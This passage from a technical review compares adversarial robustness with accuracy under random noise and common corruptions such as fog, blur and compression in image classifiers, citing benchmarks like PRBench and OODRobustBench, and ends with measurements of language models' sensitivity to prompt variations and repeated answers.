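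### Networks with the same attack result

PRBench includes eight network designs trained on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary version of each design to zero. The next table compares the ordinary versions with the PGD-trained ones, using the lower bound on accuracy over all images in uniform noise of radius 0.12. The vision transformers, DeiT and ViT, all started from pretrained weights.

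| Network | Ordinary, in noise | PGD-trained, in noise | PGD-trained, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 48.6% | 76.2% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 79.5% | 46.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 53.1% | 82.6% | 46.7% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 70.2% | 75.0% | 42.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 81.4% | 83.3% | 41.9% |
| ViT-Small | 81.7% | 80.3% | 38.5% |
| ViT-Base | 80.3% | 84.6% | 42.6% |
| ViT-Large | 86.7% | 85.6% | 43.1% |

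The ordinary networks' accuracy under noise ranges from 45% to 87%, although they all have the same accuracy under attack. The PGD-trained networks score between 75% and 86% under noise. Substantial resistance to AutoAttack was therefore a fairly good sign of high noise accuracy here, but a lack of resistance was almost useless for predicting noise accuracy. ViT-Large did slightly better under noise without adversarial training than with it. Its size and pretraining may both have helped, but their effects can't be separated here because only the transformers were pretrained.

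Among networks that all had some attack resistance, the amount was a poor guide to accuracy in noise. Of the seven ResNet-18 networks in the first table that trained on adversarial examples, CLP has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack but ranks sixth in noise at 0.12, after the correction for clean accuracy. AT-PR and KL-PGD have the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack and the highest in noise. The seven rank in the same order by clean accuracy as by accuracy in noise. Their AutoAttack results differ by only five points, so a positive relation could still exist over a wider range, but small differences in attack accuracy are a bad basis for choosing a model for noisy use.

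The results also depend on the dataset. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the ordinary ResNet-18 is more accurate than the PGD-trained one even at 0.12, with 89.8% against 88.1%, and the Gaussian-trained version reaches 94.1%. On MNIST, where the noise tests used radii up to 0.45, the PGD-trained network kept 90.4% of its correct answers in the strongest Gaussian noise, while a network trained on Laplace noise kept 99.5%. Thresholding, which helped Mądry's MNIST network against small changes but not large ones, may also explain the PGD-trained network's result here.

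### The claim that the two kinds of robustness are independent

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. They sorted part of ImageNet into five broad categories, such as birds and dogs, and trained several ResNet-18 networks on those images. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. They averaged it over ten kinds of change, including Gaussian noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and shifts in position.

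The ordinary network scored 0.85 on average, and four networks trained on different attacks scored 0.84 or 0.85. A network trained on all ten kinds of change scored 0.97, but it scored 0.01 under PGD, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network.

The last network's failure against PGD agrees with PRBench, where training on noise gave no protection from strong attacks. The apparent conflict concerns the networks trained on attacks, and it comes from averaging their scores over noise and other image changes. Under Gaussian noise they scored between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network, and under blur they scored at least 0.91, compared with 0.78. But at low contrast they scored between 0.73 and 0.78, compared with 0.87, and they also did worse than the ordinary network when brightness, colour or position changed. Attack resistance did go with better accuracy under noise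 in this experiment, but the losses on other changes cancelled the gain in the average.

The average also depends on which changes it includes. Laugros and colleagues began with three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, then kept only one of each because training on one noise or blur protected a network from the others of its type. This sensibly avoided counting the same ability several times. If they had kept all seven, and the extra ones had behaved like the noise or blur they kept, the average would be about 0.88 for the PGD-trained network and 0.83 for the ordinary one, and the two kinds of robustness would have seemed related.

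The choice of models may also contribute to the difference. Laugros and colleagues gave each training example a random attack strength between about 1 and 13 brightness steps, while Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 8. Both studies use measures that don't show a loss of clean accuracy.

### The training radius and the noise level

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on corrupted images, depending on the training radius. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) tested CIFAR-10 networks trained at several L-infinity radii on 15 common corruptions, including several kinds of noise, at five levels of severity. An ordinary network averaged about 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training with a radius of 1 brightness step raised the average to 82.7%, but the usual radius of 8 steps lowered it to 73.8%.

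Earlier researchers had mostly tested public models trained to resist attacks as well as possible, and many concluded that adversarial training does not help with corruptions. Kireev and colleagues attribute the poor result at large radii to the loss of accuracy on clean images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones. At a radius of 1 step, clean accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network.

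A radius of 1 step may not be best for every use. In PRBench, networks trained at 8 steps did far better than the ordinary ResNet-18 in strong uniform noise. Training with a small radius reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, whereas a large radius may help if the noise in use is strong. A developer who knows the likely noise can choose the radius by testing on it, but choosing the model with the highest accuracy under attack would tend to give a radius too large for light noise.

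Training on noise has a similar problem, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. They trained a network on images with Gaussian noise at a fixed σ of 0.05, then measured its loss on test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, even as the noise decreased toward 0.

This overfitting can happen because Gaussian noise of one strength moves every image almost the same distance. Training on that noise lowers the loss at that distance but doesn't ensure a low loss closer to the original image. An adversarial example can lie anywhere within the training radius, and Kireev and colleagues did not see the same overfitting in a network trained on L2 attacks.

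Their remedy is to add noise to only half of the images in each training batch. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. On 100 categories of ImageNet, ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy on the corruptions. Adding noise to every image lowered this slightly to 46.7%, while adding noise to half of them raised it to 55.2%. The benchmark includes Gaussian noise, so these gains come partly from training on one of the test corruptions.

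Zhang and colleagues added noise to every training image and used one training radius, even for networks they tested at four times that radius. Mixing in clean images or training on stronger noise might have narrowed the remaining gap between noise training and adversarial training. The PRBench results for strong noise therefore cover only one simple form of noise training.

### Attack resistance and adversarial training as separate causes

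The attack-resistant networks in these studies all went through some form of adversarial training. Their better accuracy under noise could therefore come from the resistance itself or from other effects of the training. One way to separate these explanations is to find a network that was trained on attacks but did not become resistant.

Training on the single-step fast gradient sign method often produces such networks. The network learns to withstand that attack but remains vulnerable to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) introduces a method of the same name and includes a network of this kind in its comparison on CIFAR-10. The table gives the paper's ResNet-18 results, with clean accuracy and noise accuracy multiplied as before. The multiplication is necessary because several of the published noise figures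 are higher than clean accuracy, so they can only refer to images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Under PGD | In noise at 0.1, at least | In noise at 0.2, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| Single-step attack | 0.01% | 77.5% | 52.2% |
| PGD | 45.80% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 32.53% | 78.8% | 66.5% |

The network trained on the single-step attack has practically no resistance to PGD, yet at a noise scale of 0.1 it is 31 points more accurate than the ordinary network and nearly level with the PGD-trained one. Resistance to attack cannot have caused that gain. In stronger noise, the PGD-trained network is clearly more accurate than the single-step one.

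Results for a larger network, a Wide ResNet, suggest that attack resistance matters more as the noise grows. The single-step version again had no resistance to PGD. Its accuracy in noise at 0.1 was 69.9%, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary network, but at 0.2 it was 18.4%, compared with 19.2%. A second single-step version, trained with slightly different weights on the examples, happened to avoid catastrophic overfitting and had 42.6% accuracy under PGD. It scored about the same as the first version at 0.1 (71.4%) but much higher at 0.2 (56.9%). This is only one pair of networks, and something other than attack resistance may have caused the difference.

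A network can also become more robust to corruptions without training on adversarial attacks. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reset the first layers of a network to an earlier stage of training and then let them change only slowly. This raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 43.1%.

### A method that trades attack resistance for noise accuracy

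Probabilistic adversarial training starts from an upper bound on the error rate in noise. When a network misclassifies an image, some wrong category has at least as high a probability as the correct one, so the correct category's probability is at most one half. The cross-entropy loss on that image is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss over noisy copies is 0.07, the network can misclassify at most about 10% of them, because a larger share of errors would by itself push the average above 0.07. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir write the bound in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel and leave this relation. Lowering the average loss in noise therefore lowers the maximum possible error rate.

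Ordinary training on Gaussian noise already lowers that average. The new method estimates it from adversarial examples instead. Its attack starts from a random image and alternates between adding noise and taking a step that raises the loss while moving closer to the original. The method gives less weight to examples with a high loss, to correct for the attack's bias toward them. The paper's convergence theorem implies that, with exact weights and enough examples, this would be equivalent to training on Gaussian noise.

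In practice, the training uses one adversarial example per image and compares weights across different images, so strong weighting would almost remove the hardest images from training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir therefore make the weights nearly equal. In their example setting, an increase of 10 in the loss reduces the weight by only 1%. This makes the method close to adversarial training with a more random attack. When trained without any weights, ResNet-18 still kept 79.8% of its correct answers at a noise scale of 0.2, compared with 80.6% with the weights and 77.0% after PGD training. Most of the gain over PGD training at that scale seems to come from the attack rather than the weighting.

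The comparison does not include a network trained on plain noise, so it can't show whether the extra computation is worthwhile for someone who cares only about noise. But it does include a clear case in which choosing a model by its accuracy under attack would mean choosing the one less robust to noise. Among the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, MART had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 51.3%, compared with 32.5% for the new method. In noise at 0.2, after the correction for clean accuracy, MART reached 61.5% and the new method 66.5%.

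## Blur, fog, compression and other changes that are not random noise

Training on attacks made most networks more accurate in strong random noise, but many of the changes an image goes through in use are not random noise. Fog lightens a scene, a dirty lens blurs it, and a phone compresses the file. Researchers measure the effects of such changes with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which are copies of standard test sets with common corruptions added. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost and fog) and digital changes such as low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity. A program applies them in the same way for every model, without searching for the version that causes the most errors.

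### Gains in noise, losses in fog and low contrast

Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to test an ordinary network, Mądry's adversarially trained network, and a network trained on Gaussian noise with a σ of up to 0.1. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
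| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both kinds of training raise the overall average in the bottom row by nearly five points, but that average doesn't show how much the effect varies between types of corruption. The adversarially trained network is 29 points more accurate than the ordinary one in glass blur and 18 points less accurate in fog. A user whose cameras often face fog would be better off with the ordinary network, even though it has no resistance to attack.

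The losses grow with severity. At the mildest contrast change, the adversarially trained network is eight points less accurate than the ordinary one, about the same gap as on clean images. At the most severe, its accuracy is 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. The noise-trained network's accuracy falls even further, from 90.5% at the mildest change to 19.4% at the most severe, where guessing would give 10%.

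In the detailed tables from Ford and colleagues, the fall from 85.7% to 55.3% is a result for contrast, though some accounts of this experiment report it as a result for fog. In the most severe fog, accuracy was 76.6% for the ordinary network and 44.2% for the adversarially trained one. This loss is slightly larger than the one for contrast, so the conclusion stands.

The geometry in the earlier sections helps explain why attack distance is a poor guide here. Take a CIFAR-10 image whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their mean. Halving its contrast moves it a distance of 5.5, as far as typical Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.1. The noise goes in a random direction and crosses a flat boundary 0.233 away in 1% of draws. The contrast change always goes in the same direction, so for the same attack distance of 0.233, the network gets the low-contrast image wrong every time if at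 least 4.2% of the change's length points towards the boundary, and never otherwise.

### Compression after noise

The published ImageNet-C images are JPEGs, so each one was compressed after the main corruption. Ford and colleagues found that this compression greatly affected an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise. At the most severe noise level, the network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the Gaussian noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". The two versions are hard for a person to tell apart, and nobody had chosen the compression artefacts to mislead the network.

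Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 67.5% accurate on uncompressed images, and the ordinary network was 40.3% accurate. When the noisy images were compressed, the accuracies were 40.3% and 36.6%, so compression removed most of the benefit of noise training. With JPEG compression alone, the noise-trained network was again more accurate, by 63.6% to 56.2%. It did well on noise and compression separately but not on noisy images that had been compressed, which are what a camera produces in poor light.

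Compression can also hide a weakness. In the most severe fog, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 11 points below the ordinary one's on uncompressed images, but less than three points below it on the published, compressed files. Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by eight points and hardly changed the noise-trained one's. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

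### Fine detail and broad patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains many of these gains and losses by spatial frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad and gradual, like the change in brightness across a sky. High-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next and make up fine detail, including grain.

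Their main test adds one wave at a time to an image:

x̃ = x + r · v · U

Here U is a single wave pattern scaled to an L2 length of 1, v is the strength of the perturbation, and r is randomly 1 or −1. Repeating this for every frequency gives a map of the frequencies at which a network makes mistakes. On CIFAR-10, with v set to 4, the ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much more robust to high frequencies, but slightly less robust to the lowest ones.

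A second test used random noise, filtered to keep only a chosen band of frequencies and then rescaled to an L2 norm of 8. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two on the lowest-frequency noise, but far more than either on high-frequency noise. Which network is more robust to random noise can therefore depend on the noise's frequencies, even when its size is fixed.

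Most of the variation in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes, and a network trained on noisy images does best by relying on the broad shapes. Fog and low contrast mainly alter those shapes. Fine detail would help in such conditions because it carries a lot of information. One network trained and tested on only the high-frequency part of ImageNet photographs, which is almost invisible to people, reached 50% accuracy.

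Yin and colleagues checked this explanation by putting a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network and training it without any attacks or added noise. The full results in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* show a similar pattern of gains and losses:

| Corruption | Ordinary | With fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 89.3% |
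| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% |

This is good evidence that reliance on broad patterns is enough to cause the trade-off, because the filter changes little else about the network.

The account does not work for every corruption. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", which is random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Training on it made a network more robust to low-frequency waves, but accuracy on the benchmark's fog images fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. The frequencies in fog noise do not combine into a picture of fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns because photographs contain much less fine detail. Knowing the frequencies of a disturbance is therefore not enough to predict whether training on similar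 noise will help.

Adversarial perturbations also differ in frequency from one network to another. Against an ordinary network, PGD mostly adds high-frequency patterns, which is why several researchers proposed JPEG compression as a defence. Those defences failed because perturbations at almost every other frequency can also cause errors in an ordinary network. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations have roughly the same mix of frequencies as natural photographs.

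### What the average hides

Adversarial training can appear to help or hurt depending on the summary statistic. In Yin and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised average accuracy over the corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it made the mean corruption error worse, at 108 compared with 100 for the ordinary network. This measure divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate and averages the ratios, so it gives more weight to corruptions that cause the ordinary network few errors. For brightness changes, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6. For glass blur, it fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. The glass blur change is three times as large in percentage points, but the brightness change affects the score more.

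AutoAugment, a training method that applies a varied mixture of image transformations, did better by both measures, with an average accuracy of 86.1% and a mean corruption error of 64. Yin and colleagues got these results even after removing the brightness and contrast transformations, which would have overlapped with the test. The network was less accurate than the ordinary one only on pixelated images. AutoAugment involves no adversarial attacks, and its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean images.

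Some researchers conclude from results like these that robustness to small, norm-bounded perturbations is mostly unrelated to security and to robustness in the real world. They think networks fail under changed conditions because they rely on superficial patterns that predict the right answer in the training data, and that adversarial training replaces some of these patterns with others. They therefore see adversarial examples as one symptom among many and recommend testing a much wider range of changes.

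Researchers who had proposed that adversarial examples come from real but fragile patterns in the data largely agreed, and accepted that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small part of what a model should withstand. But they had used such perturbations to show that networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive, and finding more such patterns would support their case. They also pointed out that most people in the field had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lose, not as a sign of useful but fragile patterns.

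Describing attack resistance as "mostly detached" from robustness to other image changes fits the results for fog and contrast, where attack-resistant networks were less accurate. The description is too strong for noise and some kinds of blur. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training removed more than half of the ordinary network's errors on glass blur and shot noise.

### When adversarial training favours the wrong feature

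Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a simpler case in which they can calculate how adversarial training affects a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. For example, most water birds in a well-known collection of bird photographs appear in front of water, so a classifier that relies on the background will fail when a water bird appears on land.

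The theory covers linear classifiers with one core feature, which always agrees with the label, and one spurious feature, which agrees with it in only some training examples. Wang and colleagues train a classifier, use a single-step attack to perturb the training data, train a second classifier on the perturbed data, and test it on data where the spurious correlation no longer holds.

The outcome depends on which feature separates the classes more clearly. Suppose the core feature averages 3 for one class and −3 for the other, and the spurious feature averages 1 and −1, with the same spread. An L-infinity attack of size 0.5 moves both features towards the opposite class, which shrinks the averages to ±2.5 and ±0.5. The core feature was three times as strong as the spurious one and is now five times as strong, so the second classifier relies on it more. If the spurious feature separated the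 classes more clearly, the same attack would increase reliance on that feature instead.

Wang and colleagues find that L-infinity perturbations can improve accuracy under this kind of shift when the spurious correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. When the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, both L-infinity and L2 perturbations can reduce accuracy. Experiments with artificial data, including some with standard adversarial training, agreed with the theory.

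Nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are, so an assessor cannot apply these conditions directly. A background that stops matching the animal is also a very different change from blur or fog. But the mechanism resembles the one behind the frequency results. Training on perturbed images makes a network rely more on the features that best survive the perturbations, which is harmful if conditions in use damage those features.

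### Accuracy under attack on shifted data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of attack resistance under distribution shift, *OODRobustBench*. They tested 706 models, 187 of them from published work, in more than 60,000 evaluations. The benchmark's 23 data shifts are the 15 common corruptions and eight new collections of images, four for CIFAR-10 models and four for ImageNet models. It also includes six types of attack not used in training the models.

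Most of the study's results measure accuracy under attack on shifted data. An image first goes through a corruption such as fog, and then an attack adds a perturbation to the foggy image. A model can do badly on this test and still classify most foggy images correctly when there is no attack. One of the study's leading CIFAR-10 models had 44.4% accuracy under attack on shifted images but 76.0% on the same images without an attack.

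The next table shows the average loss of accuracy under attack, in percentage points. The losses on shifted data are for the attack used in training, and the losses to unseen attacks are for the original test images.

| Training data and norm | Loss on shifted data | Loss to unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 27 | 22 |

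Fog and contrast were again among the most damaging changes, with average losses of 30 and 32 points for the CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks.

In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking, the top model's resistance fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, averaged over data shifts and unseen attacks, and a much weaker model's fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. Both kept just under three fifths of their original resistance. Li and colleagues report that the most resistant models lose the most, and take this as a sign of diminishing returns, but the losses of these two models differ substantially only in percentage points (31 and 18).

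For most data shifts, a model's accuracy under attack on the original images predicts its accuracy under attack on the shifted images, with a straight line accounting for more than 90% of the variation between models. Without an attack, accuracy on the original images usually predicts accuracy on the shifted images equally well. The relation is weaker for noise, fog and contrast, especially among the best models, so an assessor who expects those conditions should measure performance in them directly.

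Someone assessing ordinary failures would most like to use accuracy under attack to predict plain accuracy on shifted data. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. The table shows why, using some of their CIFAR-10 models. Its result for shifted images weights the corruptions and the new image collections equally.

| Model | Clean images | Under attack | Shifted images, no attack |
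|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 0.1% | 80.3% |
| AS | 95.2% | 69.5% | 79.0% |
| Trained on colour-changing attacks | 93.4% | 8.5% | 78.0% |
| BDM | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Trained on PGD | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% |

The two models at the top come from a public ranking for common corruptions and have almost no resistance to attack. AS is eight times as accurate under attack as the model trained on colour changes, but the two differ by only one point on shifted images. Clean accuracy is a much better guide to accuracy on shifted images, because it puts the six models in nearly the same order. For adversarially trained models, clean accuracy also predicts plain accuracy in Gaussian noise fairly well. A straight-line fit accounts for about 80% of the variation, compared with almost none for ordinary models.

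### A model that lost 46 points in Gaussian noise

HAT is an adversarially trained model whose accuracy under attack fell by 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average of nine. It fell by 43 points with impulse noise and 38 with shot noise. HAT dropped from 22nd to 57th in the ranking. Models trained with some advanced data augmentations, including AutoAugment, had a similar but smaller loss, although AutoAugment without adversarial training had done very well in Yin and colleagues' test of plain accuracy.

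The 46-point loss is in attack resistance and does not show that HAT stops working in noise. HAT's plain accuracy fell 18.7 points, from 88.1% on clean images to 69.4% on shifted ones, while three models of similar clean accuracy lost between 18.0 and 18.4 points. Noise makes up a tenth of the shifted-image average, so if HAT's plain accuracy had collapsed in noise as its attack resistance did, it would have lost about three points more than the other three. HAT therefore appears to classify noisy images about as well as similar models do when the images have not been attacked.

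The result still matters to an assessor worried about attackers, because a test on clean images would have rated HAT slightly more resistant than some models that are far more resistant when the camera is noisy.

### Attacks that make other kinds of change

Resistance to one norm-bounded attack is a good sign of resistance to others. In OODRobustBench, a linear fit between models' resistance to the original attack and their resistance to a new one explained more than 70% of the variation between models when the new attack used a larger radius or a different norm. The fit explained almost none of the variation when L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models faced StAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their values, or LPA, which limits the change by a measure of visual similarity. Resistance to ReColor, which alters an image's colours, did rise with L-infinity resistance.

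Li and colleagues extended the straight lines to a hypothetical model with perfect accuracy under attack on the original images. On shifted data, such a model would have 66% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity norm and 43% on ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, a model that scored ten points higher on the original images scored only about one point higher on foggy ones. No existing model is close to perfect accuracy under attack, so these limits assume that the trend continues far beyond the data. The slopes come from measured models, so they are more reliable evidence that progress on the standard test carries over only partly to shifted images.

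An attack can reveal more about robustness to a natural change if it searches among versions of that change. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) tests training methods that use a model of a disturbance such as snow. One method searches for the snow model's most harmful settings and trains on the results. In the most severe snow, AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation method, reached 29.7% accuracy, while the methods built around the snow model did substantially better. In extreme snow, searching directly for the worst settings worked better than mixing random and worst-case settings. Training on severe rather than mild snow raised accuracy at the highest severity by two to three points.

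This agrees with the earlier advice to restrict an attack to the ways the disturbance itself can vary. For example, if an attack varied only the thickness and position of simulated fog and found no errors, that would be evidence that the network is robust to fog, provided the simulation resembles real fog.

### Recent results from other kinds of model

Attack tests and corruption tests also rank networks differently in medical imaging. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) compared four small networks on seven medical image datasets, with 50 training images per class, and averaged each network's rank across the datasets. Under common corruptions, ZACH-ViT came first with an average rank of 1.57, and ABMIL came third with 3.14. Under PGD, ABMIL came first with 2.00, and ZACH-ViT came second with 2.29.

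Much of this reversal comes from differences in accuracy on clean images. ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance under corruptions and 30% under PGD, the most of the four networks in both tests. ZACH-ViT kept 92% and 18%, but it started higher on most datasets. Corruptions lowered performance so little that the higher starting point decided the ranking, whereas PGD lowered it so much that the proportion kept mattered more. Someone choosing a network for blurred or noisy scans would do better to follow the corruption results. The study is small, though, and Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero did not formally test whether the differences could be due to chance.

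Detectors of AI-generated images have to handle images that websites have resized and compressed. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) designed attacks that still work after such processing. With both the attack and the processing applied, one detector's probability of scoring a random fake image above a random real one fell from 0.996 to 0.705. This result does not show how much harm resizing and compression alone would do.

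Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, add a further difficulty because the part that processes images, the encoder, often comes from a model trained for another task. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of one such model, LLaVA, with different encoders. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions. The attack has an L-infinity radius of 8 brightness steps.

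| Image encoder | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (CLIP) | 54.6% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Adversarially trained on a very large set of images with text | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The encoder trained only on ImageNet resists attacks well as a classifier, but in LLaVA it lost a third of the ordinary accuracy and kept little resistance. On questions about text in pictures, its accuracy without an attack was 9.8%, compared with 42.9% for the standard encoder. The ImageNet encoder is smaller than the other two, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an image classifier's attack score holds for a larger system that contains it.

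Malik and colleagues also added random noise to the images given to the standard version. It still answered questions about unattacked images largely as well as before, although an attack could reduce its accuracy to zero. The contrast between attacks and random noise that earlier researchers found in small classifiers thus also appears in a system that combines vision with language.

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) notes that tests of multimodal models on common corruptions are newer and mostly separate from work on attacks. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), one model's accuracy on questions about images stayed between 55% and 61% across three severities of blur, noise, JPEG compression, overexposure and underexposure. Only blur clearly lowered accuracy between the lowest and highest severity, from 59.3% to 55.3%. With overexposure, accuracy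 was higher at the highest severity than at the lowest.

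## Language models: attack results and failures in ordinary use

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a prompt. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that in ordinary use, prompts usually contain typing errors or characters misread by scanning software. People also word the same question differently or paste in unrelated text. An attack on text may make similar small edits, but it selects the ones that do the most damage.

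The model adds randomness of its own. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely one, although tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change the answer between runs. A model can therefore fail on a prompt it answered correctly earlier.

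### No agreed distance between prompts

The flat-boundary formula needs the size of the smallest error-causing change and the strength of the noise, both in the same unit. Text has no suitable unit. Adding "not" to "the drug is safe" changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning, while a dozen typing errors can leave a question clear. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the distance between lists can be measured, but the numbers differ from model to model and almost no possible list corresponds to anything a user could type.

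*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no condition instead. A change preserves the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps the information needed to find it. In the paper's checks, 99.8% of the sampled altered prompts kept all the crucial information. The condition makes the test fair, but it doesn't measure the size of a change. If an attack has to alter three words to cause an error, no formula converts that into an error rate for ordinary typing mistakes. An assessor has to measure the error rate directly on a stated mixture of variations, which is the closest text equivalent of noise accuracy.

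Romanou and colleagues applied four kinds of change to the prompts in six multiple-choice tests. Word-level changes include typing errors and words split in two. Padding puts extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. Rewording changes the vocabulary or grammar. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful variant of each kind.

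| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These drops are for the worst of several variants, so a typical variant does less harm. The models differ so much in which changes affect them that a test with one kind of change is a poor guide to the others. Padding lowered the small Llama model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected GPT-5, which was the most sensitive of the four to rewording. None of the four is a current model, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning.

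Irrelevant text can do more harm than untidy text. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which unrelated sentences sharply raised error rates, especially on math problems. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text can reduce the effect.

### Repeats and close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably current models answer easy questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of prompts, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout.

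The researchers collected six answers to every prompt from each of 18 models. They then estimated the probability of 16 correct answers in a row, four to each prompt in a family. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 1 when all six answers are correct, but only 5/15, or a third, when five are. The family's score is the product for its four prompts, so a single wrong answer out of 24 removes two thirds of it.

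| Model | One answer | Four answers to one prompt | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The first five models in the table, the best of the 18, answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right.

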